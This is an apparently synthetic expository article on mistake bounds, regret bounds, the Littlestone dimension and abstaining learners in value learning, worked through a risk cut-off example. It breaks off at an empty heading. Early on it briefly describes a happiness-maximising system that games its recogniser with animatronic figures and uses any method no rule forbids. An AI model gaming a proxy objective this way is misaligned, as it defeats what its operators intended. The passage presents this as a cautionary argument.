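# Mistake bounds, regret lower bounds and abstaining learners in value learning

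## What is being counted when a learner makes errors?

Value learning is the problem of building a machine that works out what a person wants from evidence such as the person's choices, corrections and answers to questions. At first the machine knows too little to do anything but guess or ask. Online learning theory is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners in this position, which must respond to cases one at a time and improve as they go. Its main results give an upper limit on the number of wrong guesses a learner will make, or a lower limit that no learner can beat. Theorists count several different things, and how useful a result is to the person depends on which of them it counts.

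### Why programmers cannot write a person's values down

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares (2015) argues that stating a goal in advance, rather than having the system learn it, fails for any goal people care much about. One of its examples is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a more powerful system that acts to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The second system would score best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a criticism Hibbard later accepted. A programmer could add a rule that the happiness must come from real humans, and then a rule against drugging them, but the system would still search for the highest count and would use the easiest method that no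 rule prohibited.

Soares compares learning what a person values to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a formal test for a cat, yet programs that learn from labelled examples recognise cats well. Perhaps a machine could similarly learn a person's values from labelled outcomes.

Examples can also mislead a learner. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier that was supposed to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the ones without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A safe value learner would have to notice when its examples don't settle which distinction is intended, and ask. But a system could spend its first week asking about wind patterns and reach the important questions after its operators had lost interest, so the questions need to be counted as well as the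 errors.

Some researchers doubt that there is a fixed target to learn. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that values differ between people, conflict, change over time, and may shift because of the AI systems people use. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection from written goals to learned ones, arguing that optimising toward any fixed formal object is not enough for robust alignment. The objection applies directly to the basic theorems about mistakes, because they assume a fixed target. That assumption is easiest to accept for one person's attitude to one narrow matter over a limited time.

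### Rounds, answers and feedback

A narrow matter of that kind serves as the example throughout. Imagine an assistant that carries out tasks for one person and can score the risk of any action on a scale with 1,023 steps. The person has a cut-off on this scale and wants every action above it stopped. The cut-off may be any step from 1 to 1,023, or 0 if the person wants everything stopped, so there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. The assistant knows how the scale works and that the person has a cut-off, but not which one.

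The 1,024 candidate rules are the assistant's *hypothesis class*, the set of rules or value functions that a learner considers possible. A *value function* ranks outcomes or actions by how good they are for the person served. If the cut-off is 400, the person's value function puts "stop" above "let through" for an action that scores 450, and the other way round for one that scores 380. (In reinforcement learning the same term usually means something narrower, the reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards.)

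Learning goes in rounds. In each round, the learner receives a case, such as an action with a score of 450, answers or declines to answer, and then gets feedback. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied the version in which the learner must always answer. It receives an example, predicts 0 or 1, and finds out whether the prediction was right. Every guess counts, including the first. The number of rounds counted is the *horizon*, written T. For an assistant that faces one decision a day for a year, T is 365.

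A *mistake* is a round in which the learner commits to an answer or action that is wrong, or worse than the best one by more than a stated tolerance. With a cut-off of 400, letting the 450 action through is a mistake, and so is stopping the 380 one. The tolerance matters when answers vary in quality. If the best available action is worth 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.05, an action worth 0.93 is acceptable and one worth 0.70 is a mistake. A plain count gives every mistake the same weight, so letting through an action at step 1,023 counts the same as letting one through at step 401, even if nobody can undo what the later action does.

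Declining to commit to an answer is an *abstention*. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, gives the example of a general practitioner who faces ambiguous symptoms and can either risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. A practitioner who refers the patient avoids an error, but learns the answer only if the specialist reports back. In that case the referral is a *query*, an abstention that asks a person for the answer and receives it.

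Models of learning differ in when the learner gets feedback. In Littlestone's model it gets feedback every round, whereas in some models with abstention it sees the right answer only when it abstains. If an assistant in one of these abstention models wrongly stops a harmless action instead of abstaining, it never finds out that it made a mistake.

The *mentor* is the person or system that answers queries. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one, and that a query reveals what the mentor would do in the present case. The mentor's behaviour is the benchmark, so a learner that copies the mentor loses nothing by this measure, even if the mentor allows an action that a wiser person would have stopped.

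*Regret* is the total value lost compared with a benchmark, which may be the mentor, the best action or the best single hypothesis in the class. Suppose the assistant errs 12 times over 100 rounds, and the best of the 1,024 cut-offs, picked with hindsight, would have erred 5 times. If each error loses one unit of value, the regret against that cut-off is 7.

The best cut-off could make errors only because the person did not follow any cut-off exactly. For example, the person might tolerate more risk with money than with health, so that no single number fits. Theorists call this setting *agnostic*, meaning that there may be no hypothesis in the class that is exactly right. In the *realizable* setting, some hypothesis is exactly right, so the best one makes no errors and regret against it is the learner's number of mistakes.

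### Low error, few mistakes, small regret

The most familiar guarantee in machine learning concerns random test cases. The learner first sees a batch of labelled examples, picks a hypothesis, and then uses it on new cases from the same source. MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a set of lecture notes, proves the basic result for a finite class H in the realizable setting. If the learner sees at least

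N = ln(|H|/δ) / ε

random examples and picks any hypothesis that fits them all, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will err on no more than a fraction ε of future cases. The proof is short. A hypothesis that errs more often than ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN), of fitting N independent examples by luck. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εN), and the formula makes that equal to δ.

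For the assistant, |H| is 1,024. To be 99% sure of an error rate no higher than 5%, it needs 231 random examples. That is few, but a 5% error rate over the next million actions could mean 50,000 mistakes, and the theorem allows them to fall on the actions that matter most. The guarantee also holds only if future requests resemble the examples, so it can fail if the assistant's own conduct changes which requests people send it.

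Infinite classes need a measure of size other than |H|. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. It largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension of the class of cut-offs is 1, because any single step can be labelled "stop" or "let through", depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off stops an action at step 300 and lets one through at step 700.

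A *mistake bound* limits the total number of mistakes a learner makes over any sequence of rounds, however long, with no assumption about where the cases come from. To cover the worst sequence, theorists imagine an adversary who picks each case after watching the learner. The adversary may even decide the right answers along the way, as long as some hypothesis in the class fits all of them.

The mistake bound can be very small. Suppose a guest dislikes exactly one of 1,000 dishes. A learner that always predicts "likes it" will be wrong only once, on the disliked dish. No deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) is guaranteed to make fewer mistakes, because the adversary can name a dish, wait for the prediction and declare the opposite. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner for that class, so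 here it is 1.

Mistake bounds are harder to get than low error on random cases. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) note in *Knows What It Knows* that any algorithm with a mistake bound can be turned into one that does well on random cases, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, cut-offs on a continuous risk scale still have a VC dimension of 1, as they do on a scale with 1,023 steps, but Sutherland and Hu (2025) show in *Online Learning*, their course notes at the University of British Columbia, that the Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can therefore keep the learner making mistakes forever, even though a modest random sample is enough for it to reach a low error rate.

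The third guarantee is vanishing average regret, which means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so regret divided by T goes to zero. Its advantage is that it still makes sense in the agnostic setting, where a person's answers fit no hypothesis perfectly and no finite mistake bound is possible. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, proves that for a finite hypothesis class H, some learner keeps its expected regret below √(0.5 · ln|H| · T) if it can randomise its answers and the adversary cannot foresee its random choices.

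A learner's average error can go to zero while its total error goes to infinity. For example, a learner might err only on rounds that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), while the benchmark never errs. After T rounds, the learner has made about √T mistakes. The table compares this learner with the upper bound from Shalev-Shwartz's theorem for a class of 1,024 hypotheses.

| Rounds (T) | Mistakes on square-numbered rounds | Mistakes per round | Ceiling on expected regret | Ceiling per round |
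|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,862 | 0.0019 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 18,616 | 0.00019 |

Both per-round columns shrink towards zero, while both totals grow without limit. These figures are upper bounds, and a learner may do much better on an easy sequence. But someone who knows only that average regret vanishes cannot rule out a million further mistakes. Plaut and colleagues add that each mistake may be arbitrarily harmful. In the agnostic setting, regret also leaves out the benchmark's errors. If the best cut-off is wrong in 2% of rounds, a learner with zero regret is also wrong in 2% of rounds.

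### Zero significant mistakes

A small and falling error rate is fine for spam filters or film recommendations. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from MIRI, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee, of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They conceded that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, but argued that a small mistake in a safety-critical system can have catastrophic consequences. They had reservations about conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the true one, say, 95% of the time, because that is not enough when a single error could be very bad.

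Value learning gives us another reason to distrust averages. An error rate describes cases the learner didn't choose, but a system that acts on its values seeks out the states it rates highest, including any it rates highly by mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction that has two switches and so four possible states. The humans value the states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, where the last is a crash. The agent's values match theirs on the first three states but give the crash 1.0, so the agent steers for the crash even though it is right about three states out of four.

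Their theorem generalises the example. If the humans do not value all states equally and rate none as perfect, then any test that tolerates disagreement on even one state, however many there are, will pass some value function whose pursuit leads to the worst outcome. This is a worst-case result about strong optimisation. It shows that such a function can pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one, but it is still a good reason not to be reassured by 99.9% agreement.

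A mistake bound comes closer to what Taylor and colleagues asked for, because a finite total means there is a last mistake. But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone noted that the adversary can repeat one familiar case for as long as it likes before sending a new one. The assistant might handle only actions at step 40 for ten years without a mistake, and then meet its first action at step 700 knowing no more about it than on the first day.

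Taylor and colleagues pointed to the KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner of Li and colleagues as a precedent for their demand. Every prediction it makes must be accurate, and it may abstain only a bounded number of times. Its abstentions can also come late, but in the tenth year the person would get a question about step 700 instead of a wrong guess.

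## How many mistakes must any learner make to learn a concept?

A learner that has to answer in every round can still choose how to guess, and some ways of guessing are much worse than others. Suppose the assistant cautiously assumes the lowest cut-off that fits what the person has told it so far. It begins at 0 and stops everything. If the person tolerates every action on the scale, and requests arrive in rising order of risk, the assistant wrongly stops the action at every step from 1 to 1,023. This is the worst case for a learner that follows any hypothesis that fits the past. Sutherland and Hu show that such a learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least the hypothesis it was following.

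### Halving the candidates

A better learner guesses so that each mistake rules out many hypotheses. The *halving algorithm*, which Littlestone restated from earlier work, keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit what it has seen so far and gives the answer that most of them give. If the first action scores 450, then 450 of the cut-offs (0 to 449) would stop it and 574 (450 to 1,023) would let it through, so the assistant lets it through. If the person objects, the assistant can remove those 574 cut-offs from the list.

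Whenever this learner errs, at least half of the list gave the wrong answer and drops out. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain. The true one never drops out, so at least one remains, which means that 2^M ≤ |H|, or

M ≤ log₂|H|.

With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the assistant makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, however many rounds there are and whatever the order of the requests. Doubling the number of possible cut-offs raises this limit by one. Littlestone notes that the proof still works if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, so it doesn't need to remember the rounds it got right.

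No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes. An adversary starts with the action at step 512, which exactly half of the cut-offs would stop. Whatever the assistant answers, the adversary declares the opposite correct, leaving 512 cut-offs. Each later action halves the remaining cut-offs in the same way. For example, the adversary might use steps 512, 256, 384, 448, 416, 400, 408, 404, 402 and 401. The assistant gets all ten wrong, and the verdicts fit only one cut-off, 400.

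Against a deterministic learner, an adversary who decides the answers along the way can force no more mistakes than one who fixes them in advance. Anyone who knew the assistant's program could work out its guesses beforehand, and so find a fixed cut-off and a fixed list of requests that lead to ten mistakes. The assistant can therefore make ten mistakes even with an honest person who never changes their mind, if the series of requests is unlucky.

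### The Littlestone tree

An adversary can always split cut-offs evenly, but other classes don't split so well. For the guest who dislikes exactly one of 1,000 dishes, log₂|H| is almost 10, yet an adversary can force only one mistake. Littlestone drew the adversary's options as a tree to find how many mistakes an adversary can force for any class.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives an example with four cut-offs. The scale has three steps, so the cut-off is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At the top of the tree is a case on which these candidates disagree, here the action at step 2, with one branch for each possible answer. If the true answer is "stop", cut-offs 0 and 1 remain, and the action at step 1 separates them. If it is "let through", cut-offs 2 and 3 remain, and the action at step 3 separates them. Each of the four paths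 down the tree ends at a cut-off that fits every answer along the path.

| Top case | True answer | Next case | True answer | Cut-off that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Stop | Step 1 | Stop | 0 |
| Step 2 | Stop | Step 1 | Let through | 1 |
| Step 2 | Let through | Step 3 | Stop | 2 |
| Step 2 | Let through | Step 3 | Let through | 3 |

A class *shatters* a tree if every path has a hypothesis that fits it in this way. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree whose paths all have the same length. It is 2 for four cut-offs and 10 for 1,024. With the dishes, whichever case is at the top, only one hypothesis fits the "dislikes it" branch. That branch can't go any deeper, so the dimension is 1.

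The lower bound follows from the tree. The adversary presents the case at the top, waits for the learner's prediction, declares a different answer correct and moves down the branch for that answer. In a tree of depth d the learner errs d times, and since the class shatters the tree, some hypothesis fits every answer the adversary declared correct. This strategy works against every deterministic learner, regardless of computing power.

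Some learner also makes at most d mistakes. Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* keeps the same list as halving, but when a case divides the list into two groups, it gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, not the larger size. Suppose the list has dimension d before the case. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because each would then shatter a tree of depth d, and joining the two trees under the present case would give a tree of depth d + 1 that the whole list shatters, which contradicts the list having dimension d. So at least one group has dimension below d. When the algorithm errs, the group that survives has a dimension no larger than the other's, so its dimension is below d. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 only one hypothesis remains, because any two different hypotheses disagree about some case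 and would give a tree of depth 1. The learner then makes no more mistakes.

A class of nine functions in Littlestone's paper shows that the two algorithms can behave differently. In terms of values, the functions are nine possible people, each of whom objects to some of eight actions. Five of them object to one action each, all different. The other four all object to action 6, and between them hold every combination of views on actions 7 and 8. When action 6 comes up, halving counts five against four and predicts no objection. If that is wrong, four candidates remain and the adversary can force two more mistakes with actions 7 and 8, making three. The standard optimal algorithm predicts an objection, because the group of four has dimension 2 and the group of five only 1, and it never makes more than two mistakes.

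Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, note that the dimensions are hard to calculate in general, even for a class written out in full, and that theorists know exact values for only a handful of natural classes. One of these is cut-offs. A set of c cut-offs has a Littlestone dimension of log₂ c rounded down, a result that Daga and Ramu trace to Maass and Turán. For richer classes, the lower bound still applies to every learner, but a practical learner may make many more mistakes than the bound.

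### Guessing at random

An adversary can contradict every prediction only if it knows the prediction, so this strategy fails when the assistant tosses coins that the adversary can't see. In Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz's *Agnostic Online Learning*, the adversary instead walks down the tree at random, using a fair coin to decide the true answer at each case. Each prediction is then wrong with probability one half, however the assistant chooses it, so the assistant makes five mistakes on average over ten cases. Since this is an average over all the paths, there is at least one path, meaning one fixed cut-off with one fixed list of requests, on which the assistant makes at least five mistakes in expectation.

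Randomising can therefore avoid at most half of the mistakes, and sometimes it avoids almost none. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) found the exact value of the best achievable expected number of mistakes for every class. It is half the average length of a walk down a shattered tree, where a fair coin toss decides which branch to follow at each case. The tree's paths may now differ in length, and the tree used is the one that makes the average walk longest.

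Daga and Ramu calculate that this is exactly 5 for 1,024 cut-offs. For the dishes, the adversary can go through the menu in order until the coin lands on "dislikes it". The average walk is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … cases long, which is just under 2, and half of that is just under 1. A learner that always predicts "likes it" makes only one mistake, so randomizing its predictions would not help.

### Cut-offs on a continuous scale

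Now suppose the risk score can be any real number between 0 and 1. The adversary's method, as Sutherland and Hu set it out, uses only two numbers: the highest score the person has let through so far and the lowest score the person has stopped. The adversary presents the midpoint and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. One of the two numbers then moves to the midpoint, which halves the gap. On the scale with 1,023 steps, the game ended after ten rounds because no scores remained between neighbouring steps. There is always another real number between any two, so the game can continue forever and the tree has unlimited depth. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite mistake bound exists.

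The VC dimension remains 1 because it requires cut-offs that treat a fixed set of points in every possible way, whereas in a Littlestone tree the next case may depend on the previous answer. The adversary moves to 0.25 after "stop" at 0.5 and to 0.75 after "let through", so it never needs cut-offs that treat both of those scores in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension is always at least as large as the VC dimension, since an adversary can use the same case throughout each level of the tree.

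A learner that always guesses by the midpoint of the gap can make infinitely many mistakes, but they soon become tiny. After twenty mistakes, the gap is less than a millionth of the scale, so every later mistake concerns an action within a millionth of the person's cut-off. If overshooting by 0.001 does no real harm, the learner makes at most ten mistakes that matter. But even a tiny overshoot can do harm if something changes abruptly at the cut-off, as it does at a legal limit or the load at which a cable snaps.

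When cases are random, the adversary can no longer choose scores that fall in the gap. Suppose the scores come independently from one source and the assistant has already seen t of them. It can err on the next score only if that score falls in the gap, and so lies closer to the cut-off than every earlier score on the same side. All orderings of t + 1 random scores are equally likely, so the chance that the newest is the closest from below or the closest from above is at most 2/(t + 1). After 1,000 cases this is about 0.2%. Adding up the chances over a million rounds gives fewer than 28 expected mistakes, even if the assistant gets every case in the gap wrong. The total still grows roughly as the logarithm of the horizon T, so this isn't a mistake bound in the strict sense, though for most purposes it is nearly as good.

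This contrast between random and adversarial cases holds for classes in general. A learner needs the class to have a finite VC dimension when cases are random and a finite Littlestone dimension when they are adversarial. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) uses cut-offs as the simplest example of this gap, then turns to sequences that mix random and adversarial cases.

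### When no hypothesis is exactly right

All of these bounds are for the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, where only regret is worth measuring, a deterministic learner can't guarantee low regret. Krishnamurthy (2017) shows this in *Lecture 14* with just two hypotheses, "always stop" and "always let through". The adversary contradicts the learner in all T rounds, but one of the two hypotheses must be right in at least half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. To keep regret low, the learner must randomise, and the adversary must settle each answer before it sees the learner's random choice.

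Under those rules, Ben-David and colleagues showed that the Littlestone dimension d governs regret as well.

 For any class and any learner, some sequence of T rounds produces an expected regret of at least √(d·T/8).

The proof uses the same tree and divides the T rounds into d equal blocks. In every round of the first block, the adversary presents the case at the top of the tree and flips a fair coin to choose the true answer, so no learner can be right more than half the time on average. But by the end of the block, one answer has usually come up somewhat more often than the other, and a hypothesis that always gives that answer beats the learner by a small margin. The adversary then moves down the branch for the more frequent answer and uses the next case there for the next block. Because the class shatters the tree, a single hypothesis gives the more frequent answer in every block, so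 its margins over the learner add up across all d blocks.

With 1,024 cut-offs and a million rounds, each block has 100,000 rounds and an expected margin of at least 111, and the margins add up to about 1,118. Shalev-Shwartz's theorem gave an upper bound of 1,862 for the same case, so the best possible worst-case regret lies between the two. But the person's answers in this proof are coin tosses, so there is nothing in them to learn. The regret measures how well some cut-off happens to fit the tosses in hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence of harm than ten mistakes about a person who has a definite cut-off.

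Matching the lower bound is harder for infinite classes, because a learner can't keep a score for infinitely many hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues instead run many copies of the standard optimal algorithm, each with a different guess about the rounds in which the algorithm will err, and reverse its answer in those rounds. Since the algorithm errs at most d times on any hypothesis, one copy behaves like the best hypothesis in the class. There are at most about T^d copies, few enough for a learner to weight them by their record and choose among them at random. This left a logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed that factor, showing that the optimal regret is of order √(d·T) for every class with a finite Littlestone dimension.

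Regret is much lower than this suggests when the person is nearly consistent. If the best hypothesis errs k times, Filmus and colleagues prove that the optimal regret is of order √(k·d) + d, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For example, if the assistant knows that the best cut-off will err at most 100 times, it can keep its expected total below 145 mistakes over any number of rounds, by a bound from Ben-David and colleagues.

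### What the limit depends on

The assistant makes ten mistakes because it has to answer each case in the bisecting game before it receives the one piece of information that the case provides. A faster or cleverer assistant would do no better, because the missing information is a fact about the person.

The limit also applies to the worst sequence of cases, and a learner can make far fewer mistakes on ordinary sequences. Daga and Ramu tested this on a slightly richer class, in which the person accepts only scores within some band, as with a room that should be neither too cold nor too hot. On a scale with 1,023 steps, the learner with the best possible worst-case guarantee makes at most 18 mistakes. A simpler learner, which assumes that nothing is acceptable until it sees an acceptable case and then searches for both ends of the band, makes 19 in the worst case. But with randomly chosen bands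 and cases in random order, the simpler learner averaged 6.8 mistakes, compared with 9.0 for the worst-case optimal one.

Knowing the cases in advance helps too. An assistant might receive its whole list of tasks at the start, without knowing which ones the person would stop. With n scores on the list, only n + 1 cut-offs on the continuous scale are distinguishable, so halving makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes. For a million tasks, the limit is 19 mistakes, whereas without the list there was no limit. In *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023) prove that only three patterns are possible when the learner knows the list. If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can make every answer wrong. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as with continuous cut-offs, mistakes grow as log n. If both are finite, mistakes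 stay below a constant.

The assistant makes even fewer mistakes if it can choose the order of its tasks. It can start with the lowest-scoring action and work upwards, allowing each one until the person objects. It then makes at most one mistake, on the mildest action on the list that the person would have stopped.

Knowledge about the person matters at least as much. If the assistant assumed nothing about how the person's answers at different steps are related, an adversary could force a mistake at all 1,023 steps. Assuming that there is a cut-off reduces this to 10 mistakes, and knowing that the cut-off lies between 300 and 427 reduces it to 7. The bounds of 10 and 7 don't hold if the person has no cut-off.

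An assistant that has served many people could also give common cut-offs more weight when it takes the majority vote. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the assistant makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes with a person whose cut-off starts with a share p of the total. That limit is 3 mistakes if the cut-off starts with an eighth of the weight and 19 if it starts with a millionth, so the guarantee is weakest for people with the most unusual values.

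## How many mistakes must any learner make to learn a value function?

A cut-off is a single number, but most choices involve several considerations. An assistant that books hotels has to weigh price against noise and distance from the station, and people weigh these differently. Theorists usually model a person's preferences with a *linear* value function. Each option has d measurable features, the person gives every feature a fixed weight, and the option's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The learner can measure the features but doesn't know the weights.

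Even with only two features, money and time, this class contains every cut-off on a continuous scale. Here the cut-off is the highest price the person will pay for an hour's help. The class therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner has a finite mistake bound if every wrong choice counts. Theorists get finite bounds either by ignoring mistakes smaller than a tolerance ε or by adding up the value lost instead of counting mistakes.

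### Lasting values and passing tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what rewards someone is pursuing from how they behave. Behaviour in a single task can't identify the reward function, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A driver who takes the motorway may want to arrive early, or may want to avoid traffic lights. Amin, Jiang and Singh therefore studied an agent that acts for the same person in a long series of tasks in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

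The person's reward is modelled as the sum of two parts. The first, θ*, is unknown to the agent and stays the same from task to task. It holds the person's general values, such as health, solvency and staying within the law. The second, R, is the reward for the current task, which the agent knows. In parallel parking, R rewards getting the car into the space, while θ* includes courtesy to other drivers. Parking neatly but boxing in another car scores well on R but badly on θ* + R, the total the person wants the agent to maximise.

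In each task the agent proposes a way of acting. If its value is within ε of the best available, the person is satisfied and the agent learns nothing. Otherwise the agent has *surprised* the person, who then demonstrates the best way to act. A surprise is thus a mistake with tolerance ε. The person only has to notice when the shortfall in value is too large, not calculate it. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake, which is reasonable for a clumsy parking manoeuvre but less so for harm that shows up years later.

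A task that takes many steps still fits the linear model. A plan's features are the shares of time the agent would spend in each state of the world, with later time counting for less, and the weights are the rewards of those states. If there are too many states, a designer can describe them with fewer features. Every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of an option's features add up to at most 1.

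### Shrinking an ellipsoid

The halving algorithm can't start here because it would have to list infinitely many sets of weights. Amin and colleagues measure the volume of the remaining candidates instead of counting them. Each set of weights is a point in d-dimensional space, and the agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that is certain to contain the true weights. The agent begins with the smallest ellipsoid around all possible weights and acts as though its centre were the true weights.

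Suppose the agent's action surprises the person, who demonstrates a better one. The demonstrated action beats the agent's by more than ε under the true weights, but it doesn't beat it under the weights at the ellipsoid's centre, which the agent used to choose its action. So the true weights must lie on the side of the centre where the demonstrated action scores higher, and the agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and acts on the weights at the new centre.

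The new ellipsoid is easy to compute with, but it includes some of the points the agent has just discarded. After each surprise, its volume is guaranteed to shrink only by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is a 4.4% reduction for ten features.

The shrinking has to stop somewhere. Every point that the agent newly rules out differs from the truth by more than ε/2 on at least one weight, because two closer sets of weights can't disagree by more than ε about how much better one option is than another. A small region around the true point therefore always survives, and it is large enough to hold a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. Comparing the two volumes limits the number of surprises M over any series of tasks:

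M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε).

For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is about 1,065 surprises. It grows much faster with the number of features than with precision. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raises it to about 1,571, while having 100 features at the original tolerance raises it to about 121,000.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary plays the bisecting game on each weight separately. In each task, the agent chooses between an action that involves one weight and doing nothing, and the adversary sets the task reward so that the break-even point is the middle of that weight's remaining range. The agent is wrong almost half the time, and each answer halves the range. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof guarantees at least five mistakes in expectation.

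*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives a voting method which shows that the number of mistakes a learner must make is much closer to five than to 1,065. The method adapts halving to a finite grid of weight vectors, fine enough that one of them lies close to the true weights. Each grid point votes for every action whose value under its weights is within a small tolerance of the best, and the agent takes the action with the largest total vote. After a demonstration, the agent deletes the grid points that didn't vote for the demonstrated action. It doubles the votes of those that voted for the demonstrated action but not for the action the agent took.

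The total vote never grows, because the agent's action had at least as much approval as the demonstrated one. The grid point near the true weights never drops out, and its vote doubles with every surprise. If the grid has N points, that point starts with 1/N of the total vote and can't exceed the total, so there are at most log₂N surprises. In Amin and colleagues' setting, with ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, a grid with 40 values per weight is fine enough. This allows at most 10 · log₂40, or 53, surprises.

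That grid has 40¹⁰ points, or about ten million billion, which is too many for any computer to poll. But the count shows that d · log(1/ε) is the right order for how much the person has to teach. Most of the 1,065 comes from the ellipsoid's simple bookkeeping.

### Who chooses the tasks

An agent can stop surprising the person without knowing what the person values. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn almost nothing about the weights. But Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could surprise the agent, each weight at the centre of its ellipsoid is within ε of the true weight.

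The agent needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks itself. In the paper's construction, it builds an artificial world in which the person can either stay in the present state for good or move to a reference state worth 0, and it attaches a known reward to staying in each state. If the person stays, the lasting value of that state plus the known reward must be at least 0. If the person leaves, the sum must be at most 0. The agent then adjusts the reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. It does this for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations is of order log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on d.

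After five demonstrations, the agent's estimate of every weight is within 1/32 of the true value. That is accurate enough to keep its loss below 0.1 in any later task, whether there are ten weights or a thousand. The agent has made no mistakes during these demonstrations because the person took all the actions.

The comparison with 53 or 1,065 surprises makes the agent look somewhat better than it is. A demonstration in a world with a thousand states contains a thousand separate decisions, so the person's effort still grows with d. The agent must also be able to create any environment with any rewards, which Amin and colleagues call a strong assumption. If it can only vary the rewards in a fixed environment, it may never learn some of the weights. For example, if every available hotel is equally noisy, the person's choice among them can't show how much they mind noise.

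### Learning from the person's own choice

In *online inverse linear optimization*, the person only has to choose from a menu of options each round, rather than judge every proposal as in Amin and colleagues' setting. The learner recommends an option, then sees which one the person takes. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a hospital resident who watches which treatment the senior physician picks for each patient, but never hears the reasons or how much worse the other treatments would have been.

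The learner doesn't find out whether its recommendation was wrong, because two options can be equally good and the person takes only one. Dewasurendra points out that supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on examples of good answers, provides the same kind of feedback if the aim is to give useful answers rather than to copy one person's style.

Regret here measures how much worse the learner's recommendations are than the person's own choices, as valued by the person's own weights. Theorists usually scale the problem so that the squared weights sum to at most 1, as do the squared features of each option. A single recommendation can then lose at most 2.

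Some loss is unavoidable, which can be proved with coin tosses. Suppose a person has 100 equally strong preferences, such as window or aisle seat and early or late flight. Each preference has a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, so the squared weights add up to 1. A separate toss of a fair coin decides each sign. In each of the first 100 rounds, the learner meets a new preference and must recommend one side or the other. The right side is worth 0.1 and the wrong side −0.1, so a wrong recommendation loses 0.2.

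The learner cannot predict the current coin toss from anything it has seen, so whatever its method, it will on average make 50 mistakes and lose 50 × 0.2 = 10. With d preferences, each weight is ±1/√d, and the learner loses an average of 1/√d per round, or √d over d rounds. Because this is an average over possible people, the learner must lose at least that much on at least one of them. The construction comes from *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025).

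The square root comes from the scaling, which weakens each preference as the number of preferences grows. If each preference instead keeps its full strength, the expected loss grows in proportion to d, as in a lower bound that Dewasurendra proves. The number of wrong recommendations is d/2 in both cases. The argument also assumes that the preferences are independent. If people who like early flights usually like aisle seats too, a learner that knows this can do better than guessing.

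### From √T to √d

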